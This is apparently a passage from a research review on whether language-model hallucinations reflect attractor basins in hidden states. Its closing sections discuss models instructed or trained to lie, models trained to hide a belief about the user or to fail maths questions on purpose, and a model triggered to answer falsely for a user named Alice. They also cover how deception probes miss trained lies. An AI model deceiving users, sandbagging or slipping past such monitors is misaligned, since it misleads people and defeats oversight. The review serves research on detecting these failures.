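The 33.3% correction rate differs from the resampling baseline with p = 0.025, and from the 12.5% rate for patches from unrelated prompts with p = 0.056. Neither p-value is adjusted for choosing the best of 28 layers, and three trials on one prompt are not independent. Akarlar calls the best-layer results exploratory and recommends at least 100 trials per condition.

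### Answers that the text holds in place

A real asymmetry might remain even with better baselines, but the text the model has already written could explain it. Akarlar treats the sudden split between true and false runs as a sign of commitment to a basin, but the runs differ only because the model has sampled different tokens. Runs of a program that tossed a coin, printed the result and kept copying it would split just as suddenly.

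*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) makes the general point that if two runs first differ in the random selection of a token, the difference cannot establish that the model held different hidden commitments beforehand. Showing that an attractor exists would require further evidence, such as runs that begin with different wrong words and then approach the same state.

Patching a hidden state doesn't erase the token at that position. If a run has begun to write "Yangon", every later token can still attend to the start of the word, and the keyword search would probably keep labelling the answer false.

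The false-premise prompts suggest another reason why true answers are easier to disrupt. In Akarlar's example of a true continuation about the Amazon, the model first writes "it is called the Amazon River" and adds an objection to the premise only later. In the false one, it just continues the sentence. Many disturbances, or even a new random sample, could remove the objection, but few would produce one. Corruption would then be easier than correction even without a basin.

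Correction rose from 12.5% when Akarlar patched one token to 33.3% when he patched four in a row. He interprets this as a gradual escape from a deep basin. However, a hidden state at layer 20 of 28 already contains a lot of information about the next token, so four consecutive patches come close to supplying the true answer. Corruption also rose, from 58.3% to 75%.

He reports one preliminary result that looks more like attraction. When he removed a direction associated with hallucination from the hidden states during generation, the signal returned within two or three steps. A basin would restore it, but so would attention to the false words already generated. To tell these explanations apart, one would have to block attention to those words. Holding the text constant while removing the direction wouldn't be enough, because the model could still attend to them.

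Akarlar also argues that the prompt selects a basin before the model writes anything. A probe on the last prompt token's state at layer 15 predicted each prompt's rate of false answers with a correlation of r = 0.776. Much of this probably comes from recognising the type of prompt:

| Type of prompt | Average rate of false answers | Correlation within the type |
|---|---|---|
| Invented things | 89% | −0.05 |
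| False premises | 50% | −0.20 |
| Factual questions | 23% | 0.45 |

None of the correlations within a type was statistically significant, though the correlation of 0.45 for 14 factual questions came close (p = 0.066) and should be tested on a larger sample. The overall correlation was already 0.62 at the first layer. Akarlar accepts that the probe mainly separates types, and suggests that the prompt commits the model to a "regime" of generation. A simpler explanation is that the model represents what kind of sentence it is completing, and that some kinds lead to more false answers than others.

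There is better evidence that a model can settle on an answer before writing it. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) tracked a model's own probabilities over a limited set of answers. The probabilities stabilised before any of the answer appeared in the output, and they matched the eventual answer even when it was wrong. Probes could recover the choice from hidden states, but the directions they used depended on the experimental condition.

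So the text of the answer can't be the only thing that determines a false answer. Earlier text might still determine it, and a stable forecast doesn't require attraction, because the residual stream can carry a choice forward unchanged. An experiment could distinguish attraction from simple carrying forward by perturbing the state after the forecast has stabilised and checking whether it returns.

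### False answers that win narrowly

In many errors, the correct answer seems to be a close alternative to the wrong one. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) found that in a substantial fraction of hallucinations by instruction-tuned models, the model gave the correct concept a meaningful share of the probability. These errors became more common as model size increased. A missing basin for the correct answer doesn't explain them well, since the model has at least some knowledge of the fact.

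These errors differed from comparable correct answers in how the model divided the correct concept's probability among different wordings. For example, the right answer might have a total probability of 50%, split into 20%, 15% and 15% among three wordings that start with different tokens, while a wrong answer has 30% on a single token. A model that always outputs the most likely token would then give the wrong answer, even though the right one has a higher total probability.

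The small transformers of Ravfogel and colleagues made similar errors when they had too few dimensions for their facts. With 48 dimensions, they split the probability almost evenly between the right answer and other facts about the same subject. When they were wrong, the right answer typically ranked about third among 4,096 candidates. Because a one-layer model makes such errors in a single lookup, a larger model's answer that belongs to a neighbouring fact is, on its own, weak evidence that the neighbour's basin captured the model's state.

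Close contests fit the boundary account better than the other two, because a small push could change the winner. But Akarlar's main experiments were almost certain to find them, because he chose prompts with both true and false answers, where the model was already near a boundary.

Prompts that always produce false answers are a better place to look for false basins. Akarlar had nine prompts for which all 20 continuations were false, eight of them about invented things such as the "Treaty of Borgovia". He couldn't correct these answers with a patch from a true run because there were no true runs, but a small push doesn't require one.

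If the 20 false answers about the same treaty all differed, they would look more like drift than capture, even though the program labelled them all false. The clearest case would be a question to which a model always gives the same wrong one-token answer, because no sampled text could then hold the answer in place. If small pushes shrank there as strongly as they did for facts the model knows, with the attention outputs held fixed, there would be as much reason to think the false answer has a basin as to think the true ones do.

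## Whether a stable state signals truth or only recall

If false answers can have basins, a state that resists perturbation shows that the model has retrieved an answer, but not that the answer is true. This matters more as models get larger, because a growing share of their errors come with almost no sign of doubt in the output.

### Confident errors in larger models

Liang and colleagues tested 12 models with 0.36 to 14 billion parameters on 1,500 general-knowledge questions from each of two collections, TriviaQA and NQ-Open. They counted a wrong answer as confident if its output entropy was below 0.1. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the number of confident errors per 1,000 TriviaQA questions:

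| Model | Correct answers | Confident share of wrong answers | Confident errors per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 17.7% | 0.3% | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.2% | 5.5% | 33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.0% | 7.1% | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.0% | 21.2% | 68 |
| Mistral-7B | 69.9% | 20.2% | 61 |
| Falcon3-10B | 61.6% | 6.4% | 25 |

The largest Qwen model makes far fewer errors than the smallest, but it gives confident wrong answers much more often. On NQ-Open, it gave a confident wrong answer to about 18% of all questions. Size explains only part of this, since Mistral-7B's share is nearly three times that of the similarly sized Qwen model.

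Liang and colleagues summarise the trend in a formula:

C = exp(−c/Δ̄)

C is the confident share of wrong answers, c is a constant, and Δ̄ is the average gap between the two highest token scores when the model is wrong. They derive it in three steps:

1. A large gap means low entropy. For an entropy below 0.1, the gap has to exceed a threshold of about 5. A gap of 3.6 would be enough if only two tokens competed, but thousands of others also have a little probability.
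2. C is therefore the share of wrong answers whose gap exceeds the threshold.
3. The gaps roughly follow an exponential distribution, in which the share of values above x is exp(−x/average). Putting the threshold in place of x gives the formula, with c equal to the threshold.

For Qwen2.5-14B, the threshold is 4.75 and the average gap is 3.01, so the formula predicts a confident share of exp(−4.75/3.01), or 21%. For the smallest Qwen model, with a threshold of 5.5 and an average gap of 0.86, it predicts 0.2%. Both predictions are close to the measured values, and the formula fits 21 combinations of model and question set fairly well (r² = 0.88).

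The third step is the weakest, because a statistical test rejected the exponential distribution for two of the three models checked. The first two steps mostly restate what low entropy means, so the formula converts one measure of overconfidence into another. The formula doesn't explain why the gap grows with model size. Liang and colleagues attribute that growth to longer training pushing the top scores further apart.

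They also trained a linear probe on hidden states from about three-quarters of the way through the network, using only the less confident answers. On the confident answers, the probe detected errors with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.54 for entropy. Entropy was almost bound to do badly because all of these answers had an entropy below 0.1, but the probe's result is still a good reason to examine the model's hidden states.

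The AUROC of 0.75 doesn't mean that about 25% of confident errors leave no trace in the hidden states, although Liang and colleagues infer this from it. If half the errors were perfectly detectable and the other half looked exactly like correct answers, the AUROC would also be 0.75 (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5). A weak signal in every error could produce the same figure. To find out which errors a probe misses, researchers have to sort the errors by cause.

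### Errors that come from recall

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject, whether or not it is true. They divide answers into three categories:

- **True associations** are correct answers.
- **Associated hallucinations** are wrong answers that depend strongly on what the model has learned about the subject.
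- **Unassociated hallucinations** are wrong answers that depend on it less, such as a plausible city for a person the model knows nothing about.

Their example of an associated hallucination is "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago". Obama was born in Honolulu, but he lived and worked in Chicago for years, so the two names often appear together in training text. A model that completes the sentence with "Chicago" is drawing on that association rather than on where he was born.

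A well-formed attractor should support a learned error as firmly as a truth. A Hopfield network repairs damaged copies of a stored pattern whether the pattern is true or false. If language models form attractors in training, the size of a basin should depend on how often, and in how many wordings, the model has seen a statement. A popular misconception could then have a wider basin than an obscure fact. Liang and colleagues attribute misconceptions on TruthfulQA to a "well-formed (but misleading) basin".

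Cheang and colleagues tested whether internal signals distinguish these errors from true answers, though they didn't test for attractors. They asked LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 questions about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth. They didn't ask about birthplaces, so the Obama example is only an illustration. For each wrong answer, they stopped the model from attending to the subject's name and measured how much its next-token probabilities changed. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which in bits ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. They called an error associated if the change was larger than the average change for correct answers.

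For LLaMA, this gave 3,506 true associations, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones. Associated hallucinations were only 16% of all errors, but they were concentrated among well-known people. They made up about 29% of errors about the people with the most Wikipedia page views and 1% of errors about those with the fewest. In the group with the most views, 52% of answers were correct, 14% were associated hallucinations and 34% were unassociated hallucinations. In the group with the fewest, the shares were 5%, 1% and 94%.

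To test detection, Cheang and colleagues trained separate detectors for the two kinds of error, each on 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong answers. The table gives the AUROCs for LLaMA:

| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the last token to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
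| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Every signal detected unassociated errors well and associated errors poorly. Sampling five answers and checking whether they agreed gave a similar pattern, with an AUROC of 0.84 on unassociated errors and 0.62 on associated ones. This difference is easy to miss in an overall score. If a detector had an AUROC of 0.69 on associated errors and 0.93 on unassociated errors, its AUROC across all of LLaMA's errors would be about 0.89.

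Training the model to refuse had the same problem. After training on unassociated errors, LLaMA refused 82% of new questions of that kind. It refused questions that had produced associated errors and questions it had answered correctly at nearly the same rate, 28% and 29.5%. After training on associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new questions of that kind.

At layer 25 of 32, the last-token states of different questions were also more similar for unassociated errors, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.5, compared with about 0.2 for both correct answers and associated errors. The states for unknown facts were therefore closer together in direction than those for known ones, which doesn't fit well with the idea that a state wanders freely when the model lacks a fact. Cheang and colleagues offer a simple explanation that doesn't involve attraction. When little information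 about the subject reaches the last token, its state mostly reflects the wording that all the questions share.

### How much the labels determine the result

Cheang and colleagues defined associated errors by their dependence on attention to the subject, so attention to the subject naturally looks the same in these errors as in correct answers. They acknowledge this and cite two other interventions as independent support, corrupting the subject's hidden states and corrupting the last token's. Corrupting the subject's states isn't a very independent test, because attention is the only route from the subject to the last token. If closing that route barely changes the answer, corrupting the subject's states can't change it much either.

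The labels also select for confidence. Suppose that without the subject the model spreads its probability over many names, and the subject shifts some of it to a single name. The divergence is 0.76 if 90% shifts and 0.11 if 20% does. Errors above the threshold are therefore mostly confident, and we shouldn't expect the answer's probability to distinguish them from correct answers, so much of the 0.49 in the table follows from how the labels are defined.

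The threshold is also high, since an error counts as associated only if it depends on the subject more than the average correct answer does. Many errors that depend moderately on the subject therefore count as unassociated. Repeating the analysis with several thresholds would show whether errors get steadily harder to detect as they depend more on the subject, or whether they fall into two distinct kinds.

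The results for hidden states are more informative, because the labels don't prevent a probe from finding a sign of truth among thousands of other dimensions. If the hidden states had contained a strong sign of truth, the probes could have reached a high AUROC on associated errors too. The best probe reached 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.72), so there was some signal but not much.

That figure may be too low, because the probe used the last layer. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) found the strongest signal near layer 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. The study that reported the figure still makes a good case that detectors rely largely on recall. It also suggests that tests of the margin could easily be improved by reporting associated and unassociated errors separately.

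### What Lyapunov Probes constrain

A stability-based detector could work well in practice even if some false answers are stable. Luan and colleagues make the most direct attempt at one, placing hallucinations at the unstable boundary between stable known and unknown regions. Their detector is named after the Lyapunov function, a standard tool for proving that a system is stable. The function's value is lowest at the system's resting point and falls at every step toward it, like the height of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. Finding such a function proves that nearby states will approach the resting point.

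A Lyapunov Probe is a small network that receives hidden states from three layers, h, and the size of a perturbation, δ. It outputs a confidence V(h, δ) between 0 and 1 that the model can answer correctly. The perturbations are changes to the wording or random noise added to the hidden states, and δ is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the original and perturbed states. Training minimises

loss = error on unperturbed examples + λ × average of max(0, ∂V/∂δ)

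The first term is the usual loss for a classifier. The second is a penalty that applies whenever the probe's confidence rises with the size of the perturbation, and λ sets its weight. (The confidence is highest at the supposed resting point, so it is a Lyapunov function turned upside down.)

Luan and colleagues compared the result with an ordinary probe, using the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). AUPRC is high when a detector finds most of the positive cases with few false alarms. Random guessing's AUPRC, unlike its AUROC, depends on how common the positive cases are.

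| Model | Probe | TriviaQA | PopQA | CoQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Ordinary | 78.82 | 60.77 | 80.67 | 79.26 |
| Llama-3-8B | Lyapunov | 86.46 | 67.08 | 81.28 | 80.00 |
| Qwen-3-4B | Ordinary | 74.47 | 64.41 | 88.30 | 87.35 |
| Qwen-3-4B | Lyapunov | 79.47 | 64.02 | 89.01 | 87.48 |

PopQA contains questions about popular and obscure entities, CoQA consists of conversations about a text, and MMLU is a multiple-choice exam. With Llama-2-7B and Falcon-7B included, the Lyapunov Probe did better in 15 of 16 comparisons. The average gain was 2.3 points, but half the differences were below 0.75 points. The large gains were mostly on TriviaQA, which does test factual recall.

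The penalty seems to help there. Without it, scores on TriviaQA fell by 3 to 5 points in all four models. But removing the perturbed training examples slightly improved the results for Qwen and Falcon, which is odd if the probe works by measuring how the model responds to perturbations. The penalty may help only by reducing overfitting.

The method can't show that the model has attractors, because the penalty applies to the probe and not to the model's layers. The probe receives δ as an input, so it can learn to lower its confidence whenever δ is large, whatever the layers do with the perturbed state. Multiplying any ordinary probe's output by (1 − δ/2) would make it pass. An output of 0.8 would then fall to 0.4 at δ = 1 without any change to the language model. Luan and colleagues trained their probe's confidence to decline as δ grows, yet they present its smooth decline as evidence that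 the probe captures stability.

A function can even satisfy their condition at an unstable point. The map f(x) = 2x has a fixed point at 0 and pushes every other state away from it. The function V(x) = 1/(1 + |x|) is highest at 0 and falls with distance, as the penalty requires. Starting from 0.1, the state moves to 0.2 and 0.4, and V falls from 0.91 to 0.83 and 0.71. A true Lyapunov function turned upside down would have to rise along this path.

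A test for stability would have to evaluate a single fixed function at successive layers and check whether perturbed states approach the supposed resting point. The training loss also does not separate the three regions. Each question has one of two labels, so a confident error, a hesitant guess and "I don't know" can all count as the same kind of failure.

### Detectors that follow the state through the layers

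Other detectors use how the hidden state changes from layer to layer. If recall has characteristic dynamics, these detectors should outperform a probe on a single layer, especially on unfamiliar data, where the probe can no longer rely on peculiarities of its training set.

*ICR Probe* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a probe that measures what drives each update. At every layer, the probe compares how much attention each token receives with how closely the update points toward that token's hidden state. If the two patterns match, attention explains most of the update; otherwise, the MLP probably contributed more. This comparison gives one score per layer, and a small network uses the scores to predict whether the answer is a hallucination.

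In 10 of 12 comparisons, the ICR Probe had a higher AUROC than SAPLMA, a small neural network that uses the hidden state at one layer. It did worse only on TriviaQA, the closest of the four datasets to pure recall, with both Qwen2.5 (0.768 against SAPLMA's 0.823) and Llama-3 (0.733 against 0.765). The ICR Probe also lost less accuracy than SAPLMA when Zhang and colleagues trained it on one dataset and tested it on another. This is evidence that updates contain useful information, but the ICR score describes where an update comes from and doesn't measure whether states converge.

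Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, obtained nearly the opposite result. They gave three models true and false answers from existing datasets and recorded the hidden state at the end of each answer. Logistic regression on the best single layer reached an average AUROC of 0.952, while the ICR Probe reached only 0.578. Averaging the logistic regression predictions from five layers raised the score by 0.002. As Lee and colleagues point out, the comparison is unfair to the ICR Probe, which is meant for answers the model generates itself.

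Their simple method has the same limitation. The signal came mostly from the difference between the average state for true answers and the average state for false ones. This direction separated supplied answers almost perfectly, but when they applied it to answers that Qwen2.5-7B had generated itself, the AUROC fell to 0.477, which is about chance level. The directions for different datasets were also nearly perpendicular.

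Three further papers tested transfer, with mixed results:

- *HD-NDEs* (2025) fits differential equations to the path of the hidden state. After training on statements about companies, cities and general facts, its detectors lost less than 2% on statements about inventions, a smaller loss than for ordinary probes. The new topic came from the same family of datasets, so this was a fairly mild test.
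- *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) reports a larger advantage. Averaged over eight unfamiliar test sets, a single-layer probe scored 59.5, a detector based on the state's displacement scored 64.7, and the full method scored 73.1. The model's own likelihood averaged 55.1, but on the factual sets that comparison went the other way.
- *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found both complex detectors and linear probes close to random outside their training data, even when the new questions had a similar structure.

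Trajectory detectors therefore sometimes transfer better than single-layer probes, but the evidence for factual questions is weak. Luan and colleagues' results add little to it. Their probe's AUPRC on CoQA and PopQA was 5 to 21 points lower when they trained it on TriviaQA than when they trained it on the same dataset they tested it on. They also compared the transferred probe only with confidence measures, not with an ordinary probe trained the same way.

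Even if a trajectory detector clearly outperformed a single-layer probe, that wouldn't prove that the dynamics matter, because the detector also uses more layers. If h₁ and h₂ are the states at two layers, a linear detector of movement computes w·(h₂ − h₁). This equals w·h₂ − w·h₁, so an ordinary linear probe that receives both states can compute the same value. *PARALLAX* (2026) controls for this by giving a probe the same three layers without calculating their differences. A test of attractor dynamics would need this control as well as a comparison of perturbed states.

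### A separate code for truth

One reply to Cheang and colleagues is that a probe might find a direction for truth itself, whatever the hidden state reveals about recall. There is some published evidence for such directions, since linear probes trained to separate true statements from false ones transferred to other sets of statements. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested how well wording alone could separate them. Accuracy from wording was close to chance on most of the datasets, and the probes transferred better than wording did in the cases the paper compared.

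The truth direction can vary with the layer and the kind of statement, though. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple facts and tested them on negated versions. In layers 4 to 10, the probes were nearly perfect on the original statements but got almost all the negated ones wrong, rating true statements as false and false ones as true. This reversal disappeared in the middle layers. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) concludes that models have some truth directions that apply across many domains and others that are specific to one, so a probe's success on unfamiliar statements depends on which kind it has found.

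Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues explain in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) how such a direction could arise without anyone training the model to recognise truth. They suggest that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A model that detects a false statement can then predict the next one better by relying less on the facts it has memorised.

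Their evidence for this pattern in real text is thin. In a set of news articles, two event mentions in the same article were both labelled "certain-false" about twice as often as expected by chance. But in this kind of annotation, "false" usually means that the article reports the event as not having happened, and such a report can be true.

The proposed mechanism is more convincing. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a small transformer on pairs of statements that were either both true or both false. In a simplified version of what it learned, the token "France" contributes "+Paris − France" to a later hidden state, and "Paris" contributes "+France − Paris". If the text names Paris as the capital of France, the two contributions cancel. If the text names Rome instead, the second contribution is "+Italy − Rome" and all four terms remain, with a combined length of 2 if they are orthogonal and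 each has length 1.

Normalisation turns this difference in length into a difference in confidence. Suppose the model then adds a vector of length 1 for its next answer, "British". After the true statement, "British" is the whole vector and keeps its full strength. After the false one, the total length is √5, so rescaling reduces "British" to a strength of 0.45 and makes the prediction less certain. A linear probe can tell the two cases apart.

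In the main experiment, the network memorised the facts within about 1,000 training batches. The truth code was built on top of this recall and appeared abruptly only after about 7,500 batches. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) offers modest support from pretrained models. In two small Qwen models, truth was easier to read from attention outputs than from MLP outputs, as one would expect if attention brings the subject and the answer together for comparison.

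Ravfogel and colleagues also tested some consequences of the theory in Llama-3-8B, using statements about the languages people speak. A linear classifier separated true statements from false ones with over 95% accuracy in the middle and late layers. When the prompt began with two false sentences rather than true ones, the probability of the correct answer in the next sentence fell by a factor of about 4.5. Shifting the hidden states toward the average for true statements tended to raise that probability again. This shows that the direction of the shift affects the model's answers, but not that the direction arose as the theory describes.

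However, the mechanism compares a statement with the model's memory, not with the world. Ravfogel and colleagues say that "truth" in their small model means the most frequent answer in the training data. Such a code could flag "The capital of France is Lyon" as false in a model that remembers "Paris", but it would be much less useful when the model remembers the wrong answer.

If the model has learned only "Chicago" as Obama's birthplace, its written answer matches its memory, and the truth code should mark the answer as true. If it has also stored "Honolulu" but wrote "Chicago" because that general association was stronger, comparing the answer with its memory could reveal a conflict. Cheang and colleagues probably would not have detected this conflict, because their probe used the last token of the prompt, before the model had written an answer to compare.

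Researchers could test this by letting the model finish its associated errors, then applying a truth probe trained on other relations to the middle-layer state at the end of each answer. They should also check separately whether the model can produce the correct fact when asked in other ways. If the theory is right, the probe should mainly catch errors where the model can do so. A stability test could miss the difference between these errors and the rest, since the state behind "Chicago" might recover equally well from a small perturbation whether or not the model had also stored "Honolulu".

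## Whether recall dynamics could reveal dishonesty

A detector that compares a model's answer with the model's memory can't show whether the memory is correct, but monitoring honesty doesn't require that. A model that has learned something false and repeats it is honest, because its answer matches what it internally represents as true. A dishonest answer can also be accurate. For example, a model that internally represents Yangon as the capital of Myanmar might try to deceive a user by naming Naypyidaw, the real capital.

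### Four kinds of answer

Suppose that known facts do have basins, and that a monitor measures the margin as Liang and colleagues propose. It would face four kinds of answer:

| Case | Example | Accurate? | Honest? | Expected margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest recall | The model recalls "Paris" and writes "Paris" | Yes | Yes | Small |
| Lie | The model recalls "Paris" and writes "Lyon" | No | No | Unknown |
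| False belief | The model has learned "Yangon" for Myanmar and writes "Yangon" | No | Yes | Small |
| Invention | The model knows nothing about entity E002000 and writes "65325" | No | Unclear | Large |

When a model invents an answer, it has no belief about the code, so its answer doesn't contradict one, and it is unclear whether the answer is honest. But if the model represents that it doesn't know the code, a confident answer misrepresents what it knows.

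The monitor could flag inventions but would miss false beliefs, including many associated hallucinations such as "Chicago" for Obama's birthplace. Its reading for a lie would depend on how the model produces the lie. The margin is small if the state stays near the centre for "Paris" and the last few computations produce another word, or if the state moves all the way to a centre for "Lyon". If the state stops in between, the margin is large and the lie looks like an invention.

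The margin alone can't identify a lie. A better monitor would check which fact's centre the state is near and compare that fact with the model's answer. This could work only if the true answer, say "Paris", stays readable somewhere in the network while the model prepares to write a false one, say "Lyon".

### Inside a model that lies on instruction

In most experiments on this question, researchers tell a model to lie about facts it knows. A typical source of examples is Liars' Bench, a collection of replies that Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) reports that in the collection's instructed setting, a reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judges correctly.

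In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to judge whether statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" were true. On simple affirmative statements, Llama 3.1 8B was right 97% of the time when told to be truthful and 10% when told to deceive. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy fell from 98% to 16%. Mistral 7B still gave the right answer 92% of the time when told to deceive.

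Linear probes could predict the answer "True" or "False" from the model's state just before it, under every instruction. They worked best around layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma. Long and colleagues infer that the model preserves the fact and that later layers change only which word it outputs. The probes can't establish this, because a model that lies successfully answers "False" to every true statement and "True" to every false one. A probe for the truth and a probe for the planned answer would then divide the statements the same way, with the labels swapped.

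Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, avoided this problem by comparing runs in which Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was told to answer honestly with runs in which it was told to lie. For each instruction, they subtracted the average state for false statements from the average state for true ones at every layer. The resulting direction should be the same under both instructions if it represents the truth, but should reverse if it represents the planned answer.

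The two directions were nearly parallel until about layer 9, then turned away from each other, passed through a right angle and ended up almost opposite. So the model seems to represent whether a statement is true before it represents the answer it will give. The pattern held across many wordings of the instruction to lie, and also appeared when the researchers told the model to agree with a user's mistaken opinion.

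The late layers may still represent the truth despite the reversal. Suppose one number in the state represents whether the statement is true and another represents the planned answer. The difference between true and false statements might be (1, 3) in honest runs and (1, −3) in lying runs. The cosine similarity is then (1 − 9)/(1 + 9) = −0.8, so the directions are nearly opposite even though the first number is the same in both. One way to check would be to train a single late-layer probe for truth on honest and lying runs together, because it could succeed only by using something that tracks the truth regardless of the planned answer.

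Interventions on attention heads give some support to the idea that the model recalls the fact and then reverses it. Yang and colleagues took honest runs and replaced the outputs of selected heads with their averages over lying runs. A few heads in the middle layers accounted for most of the shift toward lying, and the directions rotated more as the shift grew. Averages over many statements can carry an instruction to lie but not the answer to a particular statement, so the model still had to compute that answer. An earlier study, *Localizing Lying in Llama* (2023), made a lying Llama 2 70B answer honestly by intervening on 46 heads, 0.9% of the total.

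But rotation also occurred when Llama had to say whether an object was to the left or right from another person's point of view, so it isn't specific to lying. On questions that the model reliably got wrong, true and false statements separated less cleanly and there was no clear direction to follow. This hints that lies and ignorance look different inside the model.

Yang and colleagues also trained a classifier on the path of each run through the layers to distinguish honest answers, successful lies and failed attempts to lie. It was right 90% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, and 77% of the time with instructions it had not seen in training. In role-plays where the model had a motive to lie but no instruction to do so, such as a salesperson working for commission, a classifier trained on instructed lies was right 68% of the time.

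The classifier may owe part of that success to detecting the instruction to lie. Along one of the directions it used, failed attempts to lie, in which the model told the truth, looked just like successful ones. A deployed monitor would usually have no such instruction to detect.

### Whether the true answer stays readable

None of these experiments tests for an attractor. Yang and colleagues followed hidden states across layers, but they didn't push a state off course to see whether it returned. Judging a statement also differs from recalling a fact, because the prompt already contains the fact in question and the model only has to accept or reject it. Nobody appears to have run the lying experiment as a test for attractors.

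The closest substitute for a direct test of dishonesty is the conflict experiment by Liang and colleagues. Even when the model gave a wrong code, its hidden state was usually nearest to the correct entity's centre. Comparing the nearest centre's code with the model's answer would therefore have exposed most of the errors that the margin missed.

That may not be the evidence of recall a lie detector needs, because the state may only have shown which entity the question was about. Every entity had exactly one code, so anyone with a list of entities and codes could look up the right one without knowing whether the model had recalled it.

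Liang and colleagues also followed 30 of these conflicts through all 36 layers and five digits. They measured whether each state was closer to a run that recalled the learned code or to a run that copied the code in the prompt. For the adapter trained on many wordings, the states stayed closer to recall throughout. However, the copying run came from the model with its adapter off, while the recall run needed the adapter on. The states may have been closer to recall because the conflict runs also had the adapter on.

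A direct test would use open questions with one-word answers. Researchers would ask for the capital of France twice, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to lie. The instructions would be of similar length, since any added text can move the state. Researchers could follow the candidate answers from layer to layer with the logit lens, which matches intermediate states with vocabulary tokens. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) uses this method to study how lies form. If "Paris" became readable before "Lyon", they would push the state at the layer where "Paris" first became readable, hold the attention outputs fixed, and see where the state went.

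Recall dynamics could help expose the lie if the state recovered toward "Paris" in a run where the model answered "Lyon". If it recovered only toward "Lyon", the lie would look like ordinary recall. Rana's results suggest the second outcome is more likely in the late layers, where the centres he found matched the answer the model was about to give, whether true or false.

### Deception probes

A dishonesty monitor based on attractor basins would have to outperform ordinary probes, which don't need attractors. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a linear probe on pairs of prompts that told a model to be honest or deceptive. They reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive replies with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

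Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found a problem in how the released code set the threshold. The code pooled individual token scores from all the calibration replies instead of first averaging the scores within each reply. Correcting this lowered detection on a role-playing dataset from 96% to 73.2%. They also note that such probes performed close to chance in many settings of Liars' Bench.

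Cooney and colleagues then ran a much broader test. They prompted 31 models, ranging from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, to lie about trivia questions that each could answer correctly under a neutral prompt. They also trained 13 models to hide something. Some acted on a belief that the user was female but denied knowing the user's gender, and others deliberately failed maths questions in English.

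The table gives the median balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies not flagged, so 0.5 is chance. The figures for prompted lies come from the base models that the team later trained to lie.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the reply itself | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
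| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Outdated probes can't explain the decline, because the team trained a new version of each detector on every trained model. For the reply probe, much of the problem is the threshold. An AUROC of 0.75 means that lies still tended to score higher than honest replies, but the threshold, which the team had set to flag 1% of ordinary replies, no longer separated the two. If the false-alarm rate stayed at 1%, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 means that the probe caught only about 5% of lies.

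The two probes also seem to fail for different reasons. When Cooney and colleagues prompted a model, without training it, to hide the user's gender, the reply probe was already at chance. The probe on "did you lie?" still reached 0.85, so fine-tuning probably caused that probe's decline.

A language model that read each model's written reasoning did best on the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. This detector had an advantage because the team had kept only lies in which the reasoning showed the hidden belief. On prompted lies, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. That is encouraging, but nobody knows whether it also holds for trained lies.

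*How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) introduced the method of asking unrelated questions. It involves asking the model a fixed list of yes-or-no questions after a suspicious answer, then classifying the pattern of replies. When the researchers replaced a truthful model's correct answers with wrong ones, the detector still gave a low probability of lying. It could therefore distinguish lies from false answers that weren't lies, which the margin can't do. However, this didn't help it with trained lies.

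### Knowing what the model believes

All these scores depend on the labels, and labelling a statement as a lie requires knowing what the model believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers currently lack examples they can confidently call strategic deception, meaning an attempt to create a false belief to achieve some goal.

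One of their examples is a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice. This could be a learned reflex, with no attempt to make Alice believe anything. Training might have stored "Lyon" as the capital of France for when Alice asks. The model would then retrieve "Lyon" like any other fact, and a basin monitor would detect nothing unusual.

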